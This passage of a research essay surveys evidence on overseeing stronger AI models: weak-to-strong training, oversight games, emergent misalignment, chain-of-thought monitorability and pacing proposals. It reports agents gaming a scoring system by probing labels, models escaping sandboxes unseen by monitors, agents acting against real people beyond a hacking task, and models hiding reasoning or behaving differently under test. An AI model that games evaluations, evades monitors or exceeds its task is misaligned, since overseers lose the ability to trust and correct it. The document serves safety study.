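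Burns and colleagues warned that their setup might make the problem look easier than it is. Future models will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes, and so at copying them, whereas GPT-4 had never learned to imitate small models. GPT-4 had also probably read human answers to many similar questions in pretraining, and no such answers will exist for superhuman tasks. The experiments also measured only whether the student could do the task, since it had no aims that conflicted with its teacher's.

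The effect of a wider gap between teacher and student varied by task. Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language questions but less on chess. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that the share recovered fell steadily as the gap widened. A developer therefore couldn't assume that a trend on one task held for another.

### Filtering the labels, and a chain that worked

A high score can also reflect abilities the student had before any teaching. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to teach one with 14 billion. On general knowledge questions, the teacher scored 52.6 percent. The student scored 79.4 percent before any teaching and 87.0 percent after training on correct answers. By the formula above, the student had already recovered 78 percent of the gap before the teacher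 was used.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only the improvement over the untaught student. By this measure, training on randomly chosen labels recovered 87 percent of the possible improvement for this pair. It recovered only 12 percent when a 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model taught a 13-billion-parameter one, even though the OLMo2 models were closer in size.

They then added a filter, which they call a trust function. A small network reads the teacher's internal activity at the end of each answer and estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. The student trains only on the answers with the highest estimates. With the filter, the Qwen3 student recovered 101 percent of the possible improvement and the OLMo2 student 96 percent. The filter nearly eliminated the large difference between the two model families, at least on these questions.

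Uzunoğlu and colleagues used chess puzzles, which provided enough data to test a chain in which each student went on to teach a larger one. The smallest Qwen3 model solved 6.9 percent of the puzzles. When it taught the 14-billion-parameter model directly, with the filter, the student solved 44.1 percent. With models of intermediate size in between, the final student solved 48.2 percent. Training on the same number of correct solutions produced only about 40 percent. The students could beat this supposed ceiling mainly because the filter picked better examples. A chess engine also rated some of the teacher's "wrong" moves as stronger than the official solutions.

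Several small steps worked better than one large one, which is encouraging for bootstrapping. But the researchers had to train the filter on puzzles whose solutions they knew. The filter also worked less well when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Even on chess, the OLMo2 student recovered only 76 percent of the possible improvement. To use such a filter for alignment, developers would need many cases that resembled the ones they were worried about and in which they already knew whether the weaker model had judged correctly.

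### AI agents search for a better method

In 2026 Anthropic used AI agents to search for better weak-to-strong methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues kept experiments quick by using small models, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model teaching a 4-billion-parameter one. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, which cost about $18,000.

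That figure may be somewhat inflated. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they found ways to cheat, such as changing a single answer and watching whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. The results on tasks the agents had not worked on are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Another leading method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. These tests changed the task but kept the same two small models, so they provide little evidence about whether results carry over to a stronger model.

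Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. Performance rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the full study it was a strong runner-up, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the small models. There is therefore no published result for the most effective method on a production-scale model.

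Wen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the method's failure on Anthropic's production data. The method uses the large model's own predictions about which answer is better to correct the teacher's labels, and on this data those predictions were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the predictions poorly, since they let the model reply only with a single letter. The result shows that a method can recover most of the gap on small models and then fail elsewhere for a reason that nobody noticed in the small-model experiments. It doesn't show that model size caused the failure, because the data and the training system changed at the same time. Wen and colleagues also warn that some ideas that fail on small models might work on more capable ones.

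### Remedies found on small models

A later Anthropic project had more success transferring methods to larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents developed training methods on models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers then applied the best method for each behavior to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

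The improvements held up on the larger models in a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also mostly held up in conversations run by Petri, an automated tool designed to provoke misbehavior over several turns. The Petri results are stronger evidence, because the researchers had used the benchmark to choose which methods to test. But the larger models were 4.7 times the size of the smaller ones, a modest increase, and researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures. Even if a fix for a known failure carried over perfectly, a larger model could have a new failure that no benchmark covers.

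Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, improve a stronger one, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Anthropic reports that Sonnet tried over 50 solutions in 60 hours and closed 65 percent of the gap between the early version's safety scores and perfect scores. The released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72 percent of that gap.

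The result is important because bootstrapping requires a weaker model to do this kind of work. However, the experiment used benchmarks to identify the best solution, whereas after a hand-off AI systems would have to make such judgments themselves. Sonnet could also try again whenever a solution failed. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive later training on other tasks. Across the main project, a monitor found cheating in 2.4 percent of the agents' runs.

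### Oversight as the gap widens

Engels and colleagues studied what happens when the stronger model is an opponent, unlike the students in the experiments above, which were not trying to fool their teachers. They pitted overseers of many ability levels against adversaries of many ability levels in four games. They measured general ability with Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on people's choices between models' answers. At a gap of 400 points, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

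Under their formula, oversight gets worse quickly as the gap in ability grows. If the game favors neither side and skill at it rises point for point with general ability, the overseer wins 50 percent of games against an equally capable opponent, 24 percent against one 200 points stronger, 9 percent against one 400 points stronger and 1 percent against one 800 points stronger.

In the actual games, skill did not rise point for point with general ability. When one model hid flaws in code and another looked for them, adversaries gained more from general ability than overseers did. In debates, judges improved with general ability, while the debaters trying to persuade them hardly did. In Mafia, general ability helped both sides, but it helped the players looking for the hidden enemy more. An overseer 400 points behind may therefore have a reasonable chance of succeeding at one kind of oversight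 and a poor chance at another.

The formula also gives a best step size when the game strongly favors the overseer. Making a step larger by *s* points multiplies its small chance of failure by 10^(*s*/400). Covering a total gap of *D* points takes *D*/*s* steps, so the overall chance of failure is roughly proportional to (*D*/*s*) × 10^(*s*/400). That chance is smallest when *s* is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 174 points. A gap of 800 points would then take four or five steps.

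Extra steps do not help when the game favors the adversary. In the code game, which falls in between, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, but a single step is best again for larger gaps because the adversary improves faster. A developer would therefore need to know how quickly each side improves before deciding how many intermediate models to build.

In the simulated escapes, stronger adversaries did no better than weaker ones, perhaps because all the models used similar strategies. The low estimate for that game therefore probably comes mostly from an advantage the game gave the escaping side. In the code game, stronger models more often produced a hidden flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. A model actually trying to deceive its overseer might improve in ways these games did not measure.

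*Thinking Out Loud* (2026) summarizes an earlier paper, "Super(ficial)-Alignment", in which weak models supervised stronger ones. The strong models appeared aligned in areas their supervisors understood but misbehaved in areas the supervisors could not evaluate, and this effect grew as the capability gap widened. If this holds more generally, the weaker model's assessment of the stronger one would be most misleading when the gap was largest.

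### Forecasting a stronger model from weaker ones

Developers can often predict a large model's average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, very accurately before they train it. Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as model size and training data increase, so developers can fit the curve to small models and extend it. But they cannot tell from the curve which tasks the large model will be able to do.

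Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined existing data on how performance on particular tasks changes as loss falls. After a mathematical transformation, performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39 percent of cases. Some abilities appeared suddenly, and performance on some tasks got worse with scale. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely. In such studies, researchers fit a trend to weaker models and check it against stronger ones that already exist, so the results don't show how often a trend will break beyond the largest existing model.

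*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's accuracy from its accuracy earlier in training and its loss on individual pieces of text. On 66 tasks, its predictions had an average error of 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard curve. It also worked on model families and tasks it was not trained on. However, because it needs the model's own earlier accuracy, developers can't make the forecast from smaller models alone. The error could also be large for a single dangerous ability even when the average is small.

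The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points to a more reliable pattern. Models with the same perplexity, a measure closely related to loss, tend to have the same capabilities. Researchers can use small models to predict a large model's loss, but this pattern helps them predict its abilities only if an earlier model has reached the same loss. The first model to reach a given loss may have abilities that nobody predicted.

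Loss is an even weaker guide to alignment. Developers shape much of a model's behavior after pretraining, and experiments in which researchers deliberately misalign models show that a small amount of further training can change that behavior a great deal while leaving the model's abilities almost intact.

### The same fault in models of different sizes

In 2025 researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick cash. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for this broad misbehavior caused by training on a narrow task. Other researchers have since produced it in many smaller models, which makes it a good test of whether a fault in one model reliably predicts faults in another.

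Training on insecure code misaligns some models more than others. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on twelve open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. They compared training on insecure code with training on secure code, and trained each open model twice. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs. In three others, including models with 30 and 70 billion parameters, the effect was clear in only one run. Larger models generally became more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the amount of misalignment. A developer who had tested only the smaller models might have dismissed the effect as noise.

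Training on reckless medical advice caused misalignment more reliably. It made all twelve models misaligned in Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, and the correlation with model size was 0.90. This result is less surprising because questions about harm and safety overlap with bad medical advice. But an earlier study that they cite found a similar difference within a single model. Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42 percent of the time after training on medical data and never after training on insecure code. The version with 8 billion parameters gave them between 0 and 9 percent of the time after the medical training. Whether tests on a small model reveal a risk in larger ones can therefore depend on which training data researchers try.

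A broader comparison found no clear relationship between model size and misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on thirteen sets of harmful or misleading examples. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible behavior. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 0.57, one with 70 billion scored 0.31, and one with 27 billion scored almost zero. The 14-billion model had lost some of its general ability, which may account for part of its high score. The 27-billion model has an unusual architecture, and the training method may have left much of it unchanged.

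These results don't necessarily contradict the trend Schreiber and Goldstein found, which came mostly from models above 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues tested no models that large. They also trained each model only once on each set of examples, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show that two runs of the same model can turn out differently.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment in which models learned repeatedly from their own outputs, with the word "Excellent" added as a fixed cue. The researchers used harmful requests and six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The increase in misalignment grew steadily with model size, and the smallest model became slightly less misaligned. The researchers think larger models make better use of the cue, which strengthens the training signal. The smaller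 models also complied with more harmful requests to begin with, so they had less room to get worse, which may explain part of the difference. The experiment covers only one model family, and the trend might differ in another.

### Symptoms and remedies

Some symptoms recur across model sizes. When Schreiber and Goldstein retrained GPT-4o, deception increased more than any other behavior. Deception was also the most affected behavior for nine of the thirteen training sets that Domingues and colleagues tested on smaller models. The smaller models' deception scores need some caution, because these models already gave many deceptive answers before the extra training.

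The overall pattern of symptoms varied much more. Many studies measure emergent misalignment with the same eight general questions. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of trained models with identical scores on these questions. In 68 percent of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one specific behavior. After training on insecure code, the models averaged zero on the eight questions, but a separate test showed a clear increase in discrimination.

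Schreiber and Goldstein also tested stopping training before the misalignment appears. Models usually learned to write insecure code first and became broadly misaligned later. The table shows the last step, out of 40, at which they found no significant misalignment in each run where it eventually appeared.

| Model | Parameters | Last safe step | Share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
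| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 24 in one run, 12 in the other | 97% and 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 8 in both runs | 93% and 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 36 | 98.5% |

The general remedy carried over well, but the stopping point did not. A developer who found Llama safe until step 28 and applied that limit to DeepSeek-V3.1 would have stopped twenty steps too late. Size alone would not have predicted the stopping point either, because the two DeepSeek models are equally large but their stopping points differ by 28 steps. Developers would have to test the stronger model itself during training, which is safe only while its failures are survivable.

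How well early stopping worked also depended on the training data. With reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared so early that stopping in time always meant losing more than a tenth of what the model was supposed to learn. Models that passed the ordinary tests also weren't always safe when Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behavior. On these prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as a version trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully misaligned version.

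According to Schreiber and Goldstein, researchers who proposed other remedies had tested each on at most two models, none with more than 32 billion parameters. Insecure code rarely causes consistent misalignment in models of that size, so they are poorly suited to testing whether a remedy works.

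## What successive deployed models show, and proposals to limit the size of each step

AI companies often replace their best models within months, and they reuse many of their safety checks on the new ones. They can see from successive models whether a check still works, but when one stops working, they can't always tell why.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Current models work through a hard problem in text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A second AI model can read this text and raise an alarm if the first seems to be planning something it shouldn't. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government research organization that tests new models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

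Written reasoning exposes a harmful plan only if the model needs to write the plan down and can't leave out the incriminating parts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that changes in training could make the text less revealing, including repeated rounds of testing and fixing that depend on reading it. Suppose a company reads a model's reasoning, catches it cheating on a training task, repairs the task and trains again. This removes the cheating that shows up in the text but leaves the cheating that doesn't. After many rounds, the company may have selected models whose reasoning doesn't reveal their cheating, even if it never rewarded or punished the text directly.

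The evidence was still reassuring in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that leading models had little control over their written reasoning.

By November, researchers at the same company expected the check to weaken. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined models' ability to solve problems without writing out any reasoning and their ability to control what their written reasoning contains. The first ability improved as pretraining made models better at predicting text. The second could increase with reinforcement learning, a later phase of training that rewards a model for good results. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, and a model that can reason silently may not be concealing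 anything. But they conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. If they are right, companies would lose part of this check through ordinary progress.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best model AISI had tested earlier could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, but the increase is nearly sevenfold. Recent models were also better at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.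 AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out of their reasoning in real use.

Developers can also monitor what a model does. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes (sealed computer environments) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of all runs, so undetected escapes made up only about 16 percent of the total. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The figure for the newest model AISI tested, whose developer it has not named, was 32 percent. The rate has therefore not risen steadily, but both recent models evaded the monitor far more often than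 earlier ones.

AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight was likely to erode. The follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found some properties weakening faster than anticipated. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

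Developers could at least find out early that a check is failing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides the monitoring of written reasoning into a chain of five conditions, the last being that the monitor catches the harm, and proposes an indicator for each. When several indicators worsen at once, the earliest in the chain shows where monitoring first failed. Like the Ariane inquiry board's review of assumptions, these indicators would show a company when to stop trusting an old check, but the company would still need a replacement.

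### Models that notice a test

According to 凤凰网, AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of both tests and training, in a passage reproduced by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*

As models get better at recognizing tests, comparisons between generations can become misleading. Suppose two successive models would each do something harmful in 5 percent of real opportunities, but never when they recognize a test. If the older model recognizes 20 percent of tests, it misbehaves in 4 percent of all tests. If the newer one recognizes 80 percent, it misbehaves in 1 percent. The company sees its failure rate fall by three-quarters and may credit its training, although the new model is as dangerous as the old one. To rule this out, the company would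 have to measure how often each model recognizes a test. It could look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning is becoming less informative.

The same doubt applies to the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt an escape. A refusal is a good sign if the model would also refuse outside a test, but the test can't show whether it would.

More realistic tests are harder for models to recognize as tests, but they can do real harm. In a test of hacking ability, AISI gave AI agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. A sealed environment would have protected those people, but it would have made the test less realistic.

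### Low risk for a temporary reason

Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be low as of July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in October in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

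A safety case based on a model's limited ability can quickly stop being valid. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is misaligned enough to attempt something catastrophic, and a 1 percent chance that such an attempt would succeed, so the overall risk is 0.1 percent. If the next model is just as likely to be that misaligned but would succeed half the time, the risk rises fiftyfold, to 5 percent. A company that had relied on the low chance of success would now have to show that an attempt was extremely unlikely. METR's review suggests that Anthropic could not yet do this with confidence.

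A series of assessments that found low risk is therefore not evidence of alignment if each one relied on what the model couldn't do. As models become more capable, evidence of alignment becomes more necessary, but some of the monitoring that would provide it becomes less effective.

### Waiting between models

One response is to give people more time with each model. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies should improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His November sequel proposes a law and describes what Anthropic has begun doing voluntarily.

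For a delay to count as iteration, people need enough time to find a model's faults, a measure of the next step that reflects how dangerous it is, and someone with the authority to cancel that step.

Anthropic postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, to January, which meets part of the first condition. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would postpone training further if necessary. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay changed Anthropic's plans. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the delay wondered whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later phases of training, as it might have done anyway.

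Anthropic will also try out a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median estimates:

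| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | Arrival of dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| A 14-day wait, used throughout AI's takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| A 60- to 90-day wait after every improvement, from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
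| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain, and the group thinks the first is slightly too low. The six-week postponement has so little effect, probably because it happens once and other research continues in the meantime, whereas a waiting period applies to each new model.

But these figures measure how much later dangerous abilities would arrive, not how much people would learn before relying on a model. Suppose a model has a fault that appears, on average, once in 30 days of observation. The chance of missing it for *t* days is *e* to the power −*t*/30, which is 63 percent for 14 days, 14 percent for 60 days and 5 percent for 90. Running many copies at once would reveal the fault sooner if it depends on the amount of use, but would help less if it develops only during a long task. After finding the fault, the staff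 would need more time to repair it and check the repair.

A waiting period that begins after training also misses some risks. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

The best argument for a 14-day wait, then, is that it provides practice. The AI Futures Project makes this argument too, but recommends a wait longer than 90 days. It believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. It favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build AI safely.

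Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which leaves little time to slow down without an agreement. If every wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the schedule by its full length, two to six waits would use up that lead. The actual delay would be shorter, because companies can do other work while they wait. Even so, a slowdown by American companies alone would leave time to study a few generations somewhat better, but probably not to invent a new way of checking models if that took years.

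### Perplexity as a measure of step size

OpenAI's leaders have proposed limiting the size of each step. In a statement of 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, which could loosen as confidence in safety methods grows. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Eight days earlier, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had suggested a way to measure the size of a step.

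Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. If it always gives the token that actually comes next a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options. In general, perplexity is *e* to the power *L*, where the loss *L* is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct one.

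OpenAI has been measuring its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and about 0.76 when models began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct token rose from 37 percent to 47 percent, and the next large change might come at about 50 percent. A small drop in loss can therefore accompany an enormous change in what models can do.

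Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit to a limit based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to monitoring written reasoning. This has an advantage over a waiting period, which could end before the milestone was reached.

Perplexity also has advantages over computing power, the more familiar measure of an AI project's size. A company that finds a more efficient training method can build a stronger model with the same computing power. A limit on computing power would miss this, while perplexity would reflect improvements in pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a reader who makes roughly this point, and considers perplexity a good candidate for tracking progress. Perplexity is also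 useful for safety in particular, because Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity are better at reasoning without writing, which is one of the ways monitoring fails.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

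Loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, lists the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
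| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, yet it was less capable than both o1 and o3. Scores for three successive Claude Sonnet models rose from 130 to 140, although their losses were almost the same.

Companies could also change the number without changing what the model can do, by adjusting its training or the format of the test. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models also divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of one quarter. The perplexity is 4 if the word is one token, but 2 if it is two tokens with a probability of one half each, although the model is just as unsure of the word. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but the companies' figures still couldn't be compared directly because, as Kaplan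 notes, each company tests its models on its own private code.

Kaplan's last objection is the most serious for verification. He warns that if companies agreed to limit pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling their written reasoning. A limit on loss alone could therefore slow the growth of unwritten reasoning but encourage training that makes written reasoning less useful for monitoring.

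Pachocki also asked for measurements besides perplexity, so the two companies' positions are closer than the exchange might suggest. Kaplan wants to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how well people oversee AI agents and how companies allocate computing power.

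A test of evasion comes closest to measuring the danger itself, but a model that recognizes the test could hold back and make the step look smaller than it is. A raw model's loss is probably much harder to fake this way, so it is worth keeping as one of several limits. Companies could then stop at whichever limit they reached first.

### Who can stop the next step

Organizations have stopped and restarted work on AI several times in 2026. After its agents acted against real people, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designed them. It had resumed most testing by October. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, which Altman and Brockman wrote came "at a real competitive cost". AISI's pause is a clear case of iteration. People saw a failure,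 stopped, made repairs and started again, which they could do only because the failure was visible and survivable.

Each organization was also stopping itself. Anthropic's training delay is unusual because no incident prompted it, but the company could end it at any time, and its American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind. OpenAI's two essays name no outside body to verify that a company has stayed within a limit or reached a milestone. Kaplan suggests a role for evaluators who work inside the companies. Much like the N1's test officers, they could discover that a problem was being ignored, but that would not give them the power to stop the company.

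Amodei would let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model when that would pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports this but expects contested judgment calls, because no one can assess the risks well. His group has more confidence in limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research. A regulator could enforce such a limit without having to show that a particular model was dangerous, though companies could still advance by using their computing power more efficiently.

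With evidence like that in METR's review, the decision would depend on who had the burden of proof. The company could go ahead if the regulator had to prove danger, but would have to wait if the company had to prove safety.

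## Ways to check a model without relying on its predecessors

A company that had to prove its newest model safe could try to examine that model directly, much as NASA fired the Saturn V's own stages on the ground. Such a test doesn't depend on how well an earlier rocket flew, but it does depend on a theory of flight conditions. NASA's theory left out the frost that protected the igniter line in ground tests but didn't form in flight. Direct checks on AI have a similar weakness. People need some reason to believe that a check would reveal the faults that matter, and most of their reasons so far come from weaker models.

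### Mathematical guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of dangerous AI should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of its safety. The guarantee has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is correct, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

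For a warehouse robot, the world model might cover the floor plan, the brakes and how fast people walk. The specification might be that the robot never hits anyone. The verifier would have to prove this for every situation the world model allows, including ones no tester would think to try. The proof wouldn't depend on how developers had trained the robot's software or whether anyone understood it. Recognizing tests wouldn't help the software pass, because the proof covers its behavior in real use.

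Engineers already write specifications like this for robots, drones and medical devices. The method gets harder to apply as an AI's work becomes more general. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, which is hard to specify because whether advice is harmful depends on so many facts about the world. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A specification could use a neural network to recognize harm, but developers would then have to verify that network.

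The world model will often have to include people, whose behavior is hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things each person might do and requiring the AI to be safe for all of them. If the range is too narrow, the proof may not cover what people really do. If it is too wide, hardly any useful action can be proven safe. For example, a car could never drive past a pedestrian if it had to be safe whatever the pedestrian did.

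Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They say that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so an accurate enough model must be possible. Finally, they point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that in their method people write those assumptions down. The last reply is good, and the Ariane inquiry board asked for much the same thing. The second is weaker, because the AI's picture of the world might be accurate but impossible for people to check.

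Small uncertainties can also add up. If the world model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, and the errors are independent, a proof covering 10,000 steps guarantees only about a 37 percent chance of safety. The real figure could be lower if the AI searches through many plans for one that passes the verifier, since some plans will pass only because the world model is wrong about them.

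Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would make proofs easier to find, and AI systems can now write computer-checked proofs of very difficult mathematics. This helps mainly with the verifier, though a claim about billions of trained numbers may still have no proof of manageable length. AI can also help people write specifications and world models in formal language, but a proof checker can confirm only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. A proof that Ariane 4's software could never overflow on Ariane 4's trajectory would have been correct, but Ariane 5, which reused that software on a different trajectory, would still have broken up. Making proofs easier to find therefore does little to answer the objections to specifying harm and modeling the world.

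Proof is attractive because a valid proof about a new model needs no evidence from its predecessors, but it depends on a world model that does need such evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. But engineers developed and corrected that theory partly by studying collapsed bridges. A world model for a very capable AI would have to predict how people and institutions respond to it, and nobody has yet observed those responses.

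### Searching for planted behaviors

Auditors can also question a model or examine its internal activity to check for hidden aims. To test how well this works, researchers plant an aim in a model and see whether auditors find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with teams of people. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used some of their techniques in a larger experiment, with an AI agent as the auditor.

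Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. These included flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. For each behavior, they trained some copies on conversations that displayed it and others on documents that described it. The models often disclosed these behaviors when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways. That made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

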